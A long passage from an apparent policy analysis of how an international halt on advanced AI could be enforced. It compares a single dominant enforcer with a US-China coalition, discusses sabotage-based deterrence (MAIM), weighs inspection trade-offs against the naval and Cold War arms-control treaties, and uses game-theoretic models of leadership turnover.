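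Historians also disagree about how much the nuclear bargain achieved. Stafford and Trager point out that several countries close to building a bomb demanded guaranteed access to civilian technology, and that the superpowers rewrote the draft treaty to include it. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, replies that newer scholarship has done much to undermine the idea of a grand bargain by showing how hard the United States worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Some studies have found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them found that joining the NPT made a weapons programme less likely. An AI enforcer would face the same problem, since technical help could shorten a lagging state's path to breakout.

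### Who restrains the enforcer

A state powerful enough to punish all the others can break the treaty without fear of punishment. Like Aarne and Petrie's certain winner, it would comply only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was high enough. The halt would therefore depend on the enforcer's leaders continuing to fear AI.

Other states might go to war before the enforcer became unbeatable. Rendall and colleagues note that states have historically fought to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They doubt such a war is likely now, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and an attack might not destroy a rival's programme. But a government that saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself could accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

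Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could reassure a rival. They use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even after gaining AI that would make doing so easy. An American promise of restraint is weak because today's penalties for breaking it may look trivial once AI has made the United States far more powerful, and because the country's leaders or their aims may change.

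Each way of backing up the promise has problems:

- Public commitments, or a law requiring Congress to approve a first strike, would make breaking the promise more embarrassing. But American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and a country with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from foreign opinion.
- Spending money to show good faith proves little, because an aggressive government would spend it too, to avoid war until it was ready to attack.
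- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. But a deposit worth 10% of today's economy would be worth only 1% of an economy that AI had made ten times as large, and the United States might take the chips back by force.
- Developers could build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. Nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable, or how to prove to a rival that no secret system lacks them.

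Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. It is more feasible under realistic uncertainty, because a rival needs only enough reassurance to prefer waiting to war. Suppose that a rival values peace at 1, its own destruction at 0 and a preventive war at 0.4. It will wait if it thinks the chance that the United States will destroy it is below 60%. The United States would destroy it only if AI can provide a decisive advantage, the United States obtains that advantage, and American leaders choose to use it to destroy the rival. If the rival thinks each step has an 80% chance given the ones before, the combined chance is 51%, which is below 60%, so it waits.

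A halt that also bound the United States, as the enforcer, would be more reassuring than most of these measures, because it would have no decisive advantage to abuse. But rivals would believe the United States was complying only if they could inspect American data centres and respond to what they found, which would mean it was no longer enforcing the treaty alone.

### When the dominant power declines

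A dominant power may lose its dominance while the treaty still depends on it for enforcement. In the example at the start of this section, a state stopped enforcing the treaty alone when its share of world power fell to a quarter. If the state begins with half, and its power grows by 1% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%, its share falls to a quarter in 56 years. If the others grow by 5%, this takes 28 years. The treaty would still be worth four times its enforcement cost to all states together, but no single state would benefit enough to enforce it alone.

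Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958, predicts that war is most likely when a rising state that is dissatisfied with the existing order catches up with the dominant one. A rising state can't easily make a credible promise to respect today's terms once it is stronger, so the declining state has a reason to act early. Under an AI treaty, a declining enforcer might also be tempted to build superintelligence to recover its position.

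One estimate in this literature is that periods of dominance last about 60 to 90 years. If American dominance began in 1945, it has already lasted 81 years. But the estimate is a weak guide because it comes from a handful of cases. The political scientists Xinru Ma and David Kang say that nearly all the cases in this research are European and date from after the 1820s, and that the research has led people to expect power transitions to cause war more often than they do.

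A halt could slow the shift of power in AI, because a lagging country that complied would not catch up at the frontier. That would help the enforcer keep its lead but give a rising power more reason to resent the treaty. The halt would not stop other countries from growing richer or building their own chip factories, and each new factory outside the enforcer's control would weaken its hold on the chip supply. But some scholars, including Robert Keohane, argue that institutions can outlive the state that built them if the other members still find them useful.

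### What an indefinite pause would require

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who helped write MIRI's draft) argued in 2023 that a long enough pause would probably require a world government. He meant restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date, which describes MIRI's proposal.

One argument compares AI restraint treaties to efforts to stop tax competition. Governments would collect more if they all kept taxes on capital high, but any country that cuts its rate attracts money from the rest, and repeated attempts to stop this have failed. A country that developed advanced AI while others held back could gain far more than a tax haven does, so the temptation to defect would be stronger. Forcing every country to take part might mean going to war with those that refused.

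Cheaper computing would make a pause harder to enforce each year. Matthew Barnett put the price of 10²⁴ FLOP at about $1 million in 2023 and thought this much computation might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. The price of computing has historically halved every two to three years. Even if a ban on chips raised prices elevenfold, progress at that rate would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Algorithms would also improve, often through small experiments and published ideas, and stopping this progress would mean policing scientific speech. Barnett concluded, with some uncertainty, that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades might take a global police state.

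The comparison with tax havens is probably too pessimistic, since powerful governments don't regard low taxes abroad as a threat to their survival. They have treated nuclear weapons that way, and the NPT has lasted more than half a century without a world government. But inspectors can control plutonium and enriched uranium more easily than ordinary computers. MIRI's draft addresses the point about prices by restricting research on better AI chips and algorithms. The case for a long halt without a police state therefore depends on whether governments can stop that research by watching a limited number of specialists and factories.

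A dominant power would need much the same reach as a world government, but it would not have to answer to the people it watched. Matthew Barnett accepted that even a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough. MIRI's researchers rate the danger much higher, so they could agree with much of what he says about the drawbacks and still want the halt.

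## Enforcement by rivals of similar strength

A treaty that relies on one dominant power can fail if that power declines or breaks the rules. The alternative is a balanced coalition, in which two or more powers of similar strength enforce the treaty on each other and on outsiders. For a halt on AI, the obvious members are the United States and China.

### Why cooperation can outlast a dominant power

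Hegemonic stability theory implies that international institutions should decay as the dominant state weakens. Keohane's *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982) lists several facts this theory doesn't explain. Institutions often change long after the balance of power does. Some outlast others that deal with the same subject. There were also far more international institutions by 1982 than in the late nineteenth century, when Britain was supposedly dominant.

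Keohane's explanation, developed in *After Hegemony* (1984), is that institutions make cooperation easier. A standing body tells each member what the others are doing, defines what counts as a breach, and saves governments from negotiating every dispute from scratch. Setting one up is the expensive part. Suppose an inspectorate costs 20 to create and 2 a year to run, and governments plan ten years ahead. If it is worth 5 a year, they will create it, because they gain 30 over the ten years after running costs, more than the 20 it costs to set up. If its value then falls to 3 a year, the ten-year gain is only 10, so nobody would create it, but its members still gain 1 a year by keeping it. Keohane concluded that institutions are easier to maintain than to create and need not decay when the power behind them declines.

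In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2016), Keohane recalls arguing in 1984 that the United States had already lost its ability to make and enforce the rules of the world economy. Many of the institutions survived, but the United States also kept much of its power, so their survival is weaker evidence than it might seem that cooperation can continue without a dominant state.

Keohane was also writing mainly about economic matters such as trade, where a government can respond to a broken promise the following year. He accepted that governments often bend or break the rules and then renegotiate them. An AI treaty could similarly tolerate late reports and disputed inspections, but it might not survive a single successful breakout. His argument is a good reason to expect a treaty's council and inspectors to outlast the political conditions that produced them, but much less reason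 to expect the strongest members to comply.

Somebody must also pay for enforcement. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1985 that a small group of states can do this in place of a dominant state. In the earlier example, where a treaty is worth 40 to the world and costs 10 to enforce, a state with less than a quarter of world power won't pay for it alone. Suppose two states have a fifth each. Each gains 8 from the treaty, so if they split the cost, each is 3 better off than with no treaty. Neither can leave enforcement to the other, because the other would stop rather than pay 10 for a benefit of 8.

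A third state of the same size makes enforcement less stable. If all three contribute, each is 4.67 better off. But if one stops, the other two are still better off continuing, so the one that stopped gets its 8 without contributing. The smallest group that can sustain enforcement is the most dependable, because each member knows that the treaty would end if it stopped contributing. Snidal also thought that a dominant state's decline could leave the world better off, with the benefits shared more fairly.

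Power alone may not be enough to enforce a treaty. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* describes great powers acting together as a "group hegemon" and argues that they also need an institution to shape their behavior.

### How the United States and China would enforce a halt

Scher and colleagues designed MIRI's draft treaty around the United States and China. They want its Executive Council to have few members so that it can change the rules quickly.

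The draft supports the United States' and China's own efforts to verify compliance, because each would otherwise assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

If one country caught the other cheating, it could restart its own programme. This threat is more credible than many sanctions, because a country does better in a mutual race (R) than by complying while its rival races (S).

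Restarting is a crude punishment, though, because it revives the race, which makes false alarms damaging. If each government has a 1% chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, the chance of at least one such mistake in fifty years is 63%. The two governments would need milder responses, such as extra inspections, when the evidence is weak.

The United States and China would also have to deal with other states. Scher and colleagues think the two could together bring in nearly all of them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning those that still refused. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a similar way against nuclear proliferation. If the United States and China both enforced the treaty, a country that lost access to American chips could not turn to China for replacements.

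Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's authority against money laundering, wants the two governments to agree in advance which warning signs to watch for, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and which work must slow or stop when they appear. Inspection would only have to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, for compliance to be the rational choice. This suits a slowdown better than a long halt, because the use of warning signs presupposes that companies are still moving towards dangerous capabilities.

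### A coalition against a common threat

MIRI's researchers expect fear of superintelligence to keep the two powers cooperating. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposed treaty to wartime alliances between enemies. Athens and Sparta put aside their rivalry to fight Persia, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it.

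MIRI prefers this comparison to one with nuclear nonproliferation, which keeps weapons from spreading but lets the great powers keep theirs, whereas a halt would bind the great powers too. MIRI also expects some governments and companies to want superintelligence so much that no threat would deter them. The coalition would therefore have to make it impossible for them to build it, much as an army defeats an enemy.

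MIRI concedes in the same essay that "Coalitions only last so long as their threat does", and its examples support this. By MIRI's dates, the longest of its seven coalitions, between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, lasted ten years, and four of the others lasted four years or less. A treaty might need to last several times as long. MIRI could reply that the danger from superintelligence, unlike an enemy army, would remain until somebody learned to control such systems. The coalition would still weaken if governments stopped believing in the danger.

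The analogy also fails because either leader of an AI coalition could become the threat by building superintelligence itself, whereas Athens could not become Persia. MIRI acknowledges that this threat is not external in the way a hostile state is. The United States and China would have to inspect each other's data centres for as long as the halt lasted, while Britain and the Soviet Union could fight Germany without inspecting each other's factories.

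### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how rivals might restrain each other even without a treaty, through what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Under MAIM, if one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They would start with covert operations or cyberattacks and could go on to physical attacks. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make such a bid.

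Unlike restarting, sabotage could stop a cheat without reviving the race. Barnett and Scher think this kind of standoff may arise by default. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 as a precedent, because it limited defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, states would similarly have to leave their AI projects somewhat exposed to sabotage.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds several problems:

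- The suggested trigger is fully automated AI research, but companies approach that gradually, and by the time a rival noticed, it might be too late to respond.
- Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. Without inspections, however, a state may not know when to carry out the threat.
- Sabotage would probably delay a project rather than end it. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other and both kept going. A delay may not deter a state that hopes to dominate the world.

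Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that it would be hard to tell who was behind an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this doesn't matter because sabotage is meant to stop a project, whoever gets the blame. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise triggers. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

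In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step in the argument. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, there is a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three steps hold is therefore about 25%.

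Even MAIM's supporters do not expect it to last for generations. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for "some years", until states can move to a system they can verify better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect it to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. MIRI suggests moving the trigger for sabotage back to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which other states can see more easily. Sabotage would then back up an agreement much like MIRI's own treaty.

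### What inspectors give away

Mutual enforcement requires each power to see much of what the other is doing. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states seldom allow this. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easy to attack or outcompete. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides can't make a deal.

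In their model, a state that cheats has some chance of finishing a new weapon before its rival reacts. Call this chance f. If it doesn't finish, the rival has a chance q of detecting the attempt. The deal ends in either case. Let b be the benefit of the deal, and g the amount by which the weapon would improve the cheat's position once the deal was over. Leaving out the cost of arming and the lower value of future benefits, cheating doesn't pay as long as

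f × g ≤ [f + (1 − f) × q] × b.

Suppose the weapon is worth five times as much as the deal. If the cheat has a 5% chance of finishing in time, the rival needs at least a 21% chance of detecting the attempt. If the cheat has a 10% chance, the rival needs at least 44%. If inspections thorough enough to give more than a 40% chance of detection would also reveal how to attack the inspected state successfully, a deal is possible when the cheat's chance of finishing is 5% but not when it is 10%.

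Improvements in chips and algorithms are a serious problem for a long halt because they make a side that cheats more likely to succeed before its rival can react. Inspectors then have to see more, and eventually they may have to see more than either side can safely show them.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would be possible however quickly a state could arm, since fast arming is just as dangerous without a deal. They assume that inspections cost almost nothing. Gan's model gives less reason for hope, partly because both countries have to pay for monitoring, and the cost can grow to exceed the treaty's value. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

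Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. They argue that Saddam Hussein did so because he feared for his regime's survival. The United States was trying to help overthrow it, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for Saddam's personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

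Scher and colleagues accept that inspections under their treaty might leak sensitive information. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how a country's best models work or what its armed forces use them for. Leaks are more dangerous under MAIM because a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a country with a free press and privately owned sites, so they may be riskier for China than for the United States.

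A neutral inspectorate could help if both sides trusted it to keep secrets. Another remedy is equipment that reports only what the treaty requires. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, a sensor at a Soviet factory showed whether each missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing technical details of permitted ones. An AI chip that reported only whether it was training a forbidden model would work on the same principle.

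### The Washington and London naval treaties

In February 1922, five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It set a ratio of 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and stopped nearly all new battleship construction for ten years. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936 and limited the smaller warships of the three largest navies.

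The naval treaties had no inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and Coe and Vaynman quote British, American and French officials who were confident they would hear of any large violation through spies or the press. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces because they couldn't easily tell civilian production from military. Inspectors could have told them apart, as Allied inspectors had in defeated Germany. But Britain feared inspections would reveal how little war material it had, and the United States feared Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

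AI resembles aircraft more than battleships in this respect. A large data centre is about as visible as a shipyard, but its chips have many civilian uses. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that rivals may disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman suggest in a footnote that the interwar powers could have made their armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, if they had been willing to lose the economic benefits. A ban on making AI chips would involve a similar trade-off.

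Cheating on the naval treaties was modest while they lasted. Japan and Italy built cruisers that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by about a tenth or more. The powers also competed in building ships whose numbers the Washington treaty had not limited, especially cruisers, which is why they met again in London. A halt that limited only chips might similarly shift competition to algorithms.

Japan ended the system lawfully. Many of its naval officers had resented the 5:3 ratio from the start, and in 1934 its government demanded equality. Britain and the United States refused. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The threat of a new naval race did not deter Japan, perhaps because the United States had not built up to its own treaty limits.

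In 1937 Japan began building the battleship Yamato, which weighed about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old treaty limit. Japan hid the construction so well that American intelligence did not learn the ship's true size until well into the Second World War. In the 1920s, governments had probably been too confident that they could detect a determined cheat without inspections.

### Arms control between Washington and Moscow

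The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced the ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on missile launchers in May 1972. Similar talks about a freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to satellites, which by 1972 had made it possible to count missile silos without inspectors. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, signed in 1979, but both sides largely observed its limits until 1986, so mutual interest could sustain restraint for a time without a treaty in force.

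The missiles that the INF Treaty banned were small and mobile, so the treaty needed inspectors. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised that it could not safely accept them itself, and the two sides settled for narrower ones. Inspections also supported New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

All three treaties have now ended.

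| Treaty | How it ended | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| ABM | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 | The need to defend against missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states |
| INF | The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left in August | A new Russian missile that it said broke the treaty |
| New START | Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 | Russia blamed Western support for Ukraine for the suspension; the treaty had reached the end of its term |

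The United States usually caught serious violations but was slow to respond. In 1983 its satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the ABM Treaty. The United States protested for years while staying in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States gave notice of withdrawal only in 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process.

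The Krasnoyarsk radar case is evidence that patience sometimes works. The United States could wait because neither one radar nor a few missiles would have given Moscow a decisive lead. But a response that took five years would be useless against an AI project that needed only months to overtake its rivals.

The two countries were also less evenly matched by 2001, when Russia was far poorer than the United States. President Putin called the American exit from the ABM Treaty a mistake but did little to punish it. The United States now wanted missile defences more than it wanted to preserve the standoff that the treaty had protected. This is a discouraging precedent for MAIM, which would also require states to remain vulnerable.

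Third countries had also become important. The missiles that worried Washington in 2001 belonged to countries such as North Korea. By 2019 American officials were also complaining that China, which had never signed the INF Treaty, was free to build the missiles that the United States had given up. China refused to join talks about limits, pointing out that its nuclear arsenal was much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

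President Biden extended New START for five years in 2021, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to new negotiations, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. The treaty allowed no second extension. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the two governments reached no formal agreement before the treaty expired. As of late 2026, no treaty limits the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Wolfsthal (2020) noted that some American analysts already saw no future for arms control treaties that need Senate approval.

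### One enforcer or two

A dominant power can watch everyone else closely, but other states can't easily check whether it is complying. Two rivals of similar strength can watch each other, and each has a reason not to misuse what its inspectors learn, because the other could do the same. Inspections can seem dangerous to a weak state when a much stronger enemy is behind them, as in Iraq. The drawback of a balanced coalition is that near-equals need more monitoring, as Gan found, since either could soon overtake the other.

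Punishment is also more credible between rivals of similar strength. Nobody could coerce a dominant power, but either of two equals can respond to a violation by restarting its programme or threatening sabotage. This deters violations only if both stay ready to act, and the American record on arms control suggests that governments often hesitate to do so. A dominant power can at least act against a small state without a rival's agreement.

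Unequal terms helped to end the naval treaties. Equal ceilings, like those in New START, avoid that grievance. A halt that banned the same training runs everywhere would look equal, but if the United States kept its larger stock of chips, China might see the treaty as unequal, like the 5:3 ratio in the naval treaties. American critics could also object, since Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. Countries that had to obey a balanced coalition might think it unfair even if its two leaders thought it fair.

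Two enforcers are likely to outlast one only if either can do the job alone. Suppose each power has an independent 1% chance every year of permanently giving up enforcement. A single enforcer then has a 61% chance of lasting fifty years. If the treaty needs both powers, its chance of lasting that long falls to 37%. If either is enough, the treaty fails only when both have given up, and the chance rises to 84%. The 84% figure applies to policing smaller countries, which the United States or China could do alone, but restraining each other requires both, so the 37% figure applies there.

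A third great power challenges either arrangement. A dominant power may treat it as a threat, while a coalition can admit it as a member. But each new member with a veto makes decisions harder to reach, and Snidal's argument implies that members of a larger group have more opportunity to leave enforcement to the others.

Three powers also find it harder to agree on ceilings. Each might want to match the other two combined, in case they allied against it. If their forces are a, b and c, the first power wants a to be at least b + c, and the second wants b to be at least a + c. Together these require c to be zero. The same reasoning applies to a and b, so all three powers can get what they want only if they all disarm. A halt avoids part of this difficulty because it bars everyone from building more advanced AI, but the three would still have to agree on how many chips each could keep.

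Enforcement by a dominant power is likely to be more durable if its lead is large and isn't shrinking, and if its own leaders fear superintelligence enough to comply when nobody can force them to. It also has an advantage when there is very little time to respond, because one government can act without waiting for a rival's consent. Few dominant powers would maintain both the lead and the fear for several decades, so this arrangement is better suited to a shorter halt.

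A balanced coalition looks more durable for a halt lasting generations, provided its members can keep the response window long. They would need limits on both compute and research, and monitoring equipment that revealed violations without exposing other secrets. Before rising powers became able to break out, the coalition would also have to admit them on terms they could accept. If the window shrank to a few weeks, equal strength would become dangerous, since either side might win by moving first.

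Neither the United States nor China is currently strong enough to force the other to stop. Any halt in the near future would therefore need both countries to enforce it, even if the United States did most of the work of controlling chips elsewhere.

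## Changes of leadership and the threat of retaliation

The United States and China could each enforce a halt by threatening to restart its own programme if the other cheats. The threat deters a government only if that government cares about the years when its rival would retaliate, and the leader who decided to cheat may have left office by then.

### How late a punishment can come

Suppose a state gets a payoff of C in each year that both sides comply. If it cheats, it gets T a year until its rival finds out L years later. Both sides then race forever, and the state gets R a year. Game theorists call this permanent punishment a grim trigger. The state values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is its discount factor, so a payoff L years away is worth δ^L as much as one today.

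Complying for ever is worth C/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth

[T × (1 − δ^L) + R × δ^L]/(1 − δ)

and complying is at least as good when

δ^L ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

Fearon (1998) derives an equivalent condition in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, using the ratio of the yearly gain from undetected cheating to the yearly loss once the rival responds.

Gan's payoffs apply to a single round of decisions, but they can serve as yearly values for illustration. With T at 3.2, C at 2.5 and R at 1.0, the fraction is 0.7/2.2, or 0.318. A state with a discount factor of 0.95 then complies if its rival would discover a breach within about 22 years.

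A leader may have a much shorter horizon than the state. A leader who has an 85% chance each year of staying in office, and who does not care what happens after leaving, gives next year a weight of 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. The longest delay that still deters this leader is about five years.

| Who decides | Weight on next year | Longest delay that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| A very patient state | 0.99 | 114 years |
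| A state with a discount factor of 0.95 | 0.95 | 22 years |
| A leader with a 95% yearly chance of staying | 0.90 | 11 years |
| A leader with an 85% yearly chance of staying | 0.81 | 5 years |
| A leader with a 75% yearly chance of staying | 0.71 | 3 years |

Term limits make the problem worse, because a president in a final term knows exactly when the punishment would begin to fall on a successor. With the same payoffs, a president who has four years left and cares about nothing afterwards complies only if discovery would take less than about 2.6 years. With one year left, the limit is about eight months. These figures are a worst case, because most presidents care about their party, their reputation and their country after they leave.

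The calculation also assumes that the rival never forgives. But a race hurts both sides, so a new government might prefer to revive the treaty. If a state with a discount factor of 0.95 expects cooperation to resume after ten years of racing, the longest delay at which retaliation still deters it falls from 22 years to 12. If it expects cooperation to resume after four years, the limit is between six and seven years.

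### Breaches that nobody can punish

The threat of retaliation does not deter a breach that wins outright. The winning state receives the cheating payoff, T, every year afterward. Because T is larger than the cooperation payoff, C, the state does better to cheat however much it values the future, and greater patience makes a permanent victory more attractive.

Fearon makes this point about any dispute in which a breach changes the later balance of power. Civil wars are an example, because a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal and seizes the state can eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently. In a model by the political scientist Tingley, caring more about the future can even make conflict more likely, because it gives a side that expects to lose bargaining strength more reason to fight now.

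If overtaking a paused leader is decisive, as in Gan's main example, punishment has to begin within 12 months, even though in theory it could wait 22 years. The 22-year limit applies only to breaches that leave the balance intact, such as hiding a few chips or running a forbidden experiment that leads nowhere. For a breakout, the chance of detecting it in time matters far more than the discount factor.

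Leaders with short horizons have less reason to start a long secret project, since a successor would get most of the benefit. For example, a project might reduce a state's yearly payoff by 0.5 for five years and then, if nobody discovered it, permanently raise that payoff from 2.5 to 3.2. To a state with a discount factor of 0.95, the gain is worth nearly five times the loss. To its leader, who has an 85% chance of staying in office each year, the gain is worth only about three quarters of the loss. Frequent changes of leader may therefore make slow breakouts less tempting, though they may also make quick ones harder to deter.

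### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

Patience makes a treaty easier to enforce, but Fearon argues that it also makes the treaty harder to agree on. Two governments that want a deal will usually disagree about its terms. In Fearon's model, each holds out for its preferred version until one gives in, even though the delay hurts both. If the deal will last for decades, each has reason to hold out for a long time to get better terms.

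In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, when both are compared with no deal. If both governments discount the future by 10% a year, the delay before they agree averages one year in the slowest equilibrium. The average rises to two years at a discount rate of 5%, and to ten years at 1%. While the United States and China argued about how many chips each could keep under a permanent halt, both would go on developing AI.

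Fearon interprets the early Cold War arms race as a contest of this kind. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. A government that believed its lead in AI was growing could make the same argument for delay.

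The outcome of the bargaining also affects later compliance. If one side got a yearly payoff of 2.0 instead of 2.5, the longest delay that would still deter it would fall from 22 years to 12. Fearon notes that weaker states will accept worse terms because they would suffer more without a deal. But a treaty lasting several decades would give such a state time to grow stronger and demand better ones.

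Governments seldom negotiate seriously over promises they expect nobody to keep. One attraction of the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere was that each superpower could easily detect the other's tests and resume its own. Past treaties are therefore a biased sample, since the parties to most of them already thought they could enforce them. An AI halt might have a worse record if leaders signed it out of fear before inspection methods were ready.

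### How short-lived leaders can keep a long treaty

A treaty can outlast the people who signed it if each leader has something to gain from the next generation. Economists study this with overlapping-generations games, in which new players join before the old ones leave. Jacques Crémer showed in 1986 that members of an organisation can keep cooperating even though each will retire.

In a simple model, an organisation has one junior and one senior member, and everyone serves one term as junior and then one as senior. A member who contributes gives up 3 and provides 2 to each of them, so the contributor loses 1. The senior never contributes, because they are about to leave. A junior who contributes loses 1 this term but gains 2 as a senior when the next junior contributes. If the junior refuses, the next junior also refuses, and the first gains nothing in either term. Contributing is therefore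 worthwhile if the junior values the next term at least half as much as the present one.

This depends on the next junior knowing what the last one did, and on everyone expecting the organisation to continue. Newcomers must also be able to withhold their contribution from someone who refused, and not get a bad record for doing so.

Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proves a much more general result, that players with limited lives can come close to any outcome that benefits them all, provided they live long enough and overlap for long enough. Punishing a cheat can also hurt the punishers, so they may need a reward that the cheat doesn't share. In Kandori's solution, as David Pearce summarizes it, the punishers wait until the cheat has died and then enjoy their reward (quoted on the economics blog yyasuda, 2005).

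A president's time in office overlaps with that of foreign leaders, though not with that of a successor. A Chinese leader who expects to deal with two more American presidents has a reason to keep a good record with the current one. Within a country, parties, armed forces and civil services continue from one leader to the next. A minister who hopes to be president in eight years might defend a treaty because it would make that future presidency safer.

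A leader who cares about the country's later years as much as the present has no horizon problem. *A "Super" Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) studies short-lived players with such preferences. In the earlier example, this leader would have the same 22-year limit as the state. But even a public-spirited successor may believe that the treaty is bad for the country, and overlapping generations can't sustain cooperation that the next generation doesn't want.

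### Punishing the leader instead of the country

Other states can aim a punishment at the leader who cheated, which can shorten it without making it harmless. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) models two countries, each of which refuses to cooperate with the other's leader if that leader cheats but resumes cooperation as soon as someone else takes over. Voters can then end the punishment by removing the leader, and may do so even if they wanted the agreement broken, because a new leader restores the benefits of cooperation.

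In their example, T is 4, C is 3 and R is 2. If the punishment falls on the country forever, leaders comply only if their discount factor is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or one half. If leaders instead lose office for cheating, and value holding it at 10 per period, a discount factor of 1/11 is enough. Punishing the leader deters better than punishing the country whenever the leader values office more than the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

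The same idea can be added to the example based on Gan's payoffs. If the leader with an 85% yearly chance of staying in office valued the job itself at 5 a year, and voters removed this leader as soon as a breach came to light, the longest delay that deters the leader would rise from about five years to eleven.

Punishing leaders instead of countries helps only if the public gains more than it loses by removing a leader. In the model, the leaders of both countries must be accountable to their publics in this way, or punishing leaders works no better than punishing countries. By this model, punishing leaders would therefore add little security between the United States and China. Senior party figures can sometimes remove a leader when voters cannot, as Soviet leaders did with Khrushchev in 1964, but outsiders can't count on it.

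McGillivray and Smith use Jordan to illustrate the clean slate. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after King Hussein refused to enforce sanctions against Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered financial and trade support to his son's government, although the country's policies hardly changed.

Resuming cooperation with a country because its leader has changed is riskier when the agreement it broke was an AI treaty. The new leader would inherit whatever any secret project had produced, including trained models and better algorithms. Rivals that resumed cooperation would let the country keep these gains unless inspectors could confirm that the new government had destroyed them.

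It is also hard to test whether voters punish leaders who break agreements. McGillivray and Smith point out that if the threat of punishment works, leaders rarely break agreements, so researchers have few cases to study.

### What happens when leaders change

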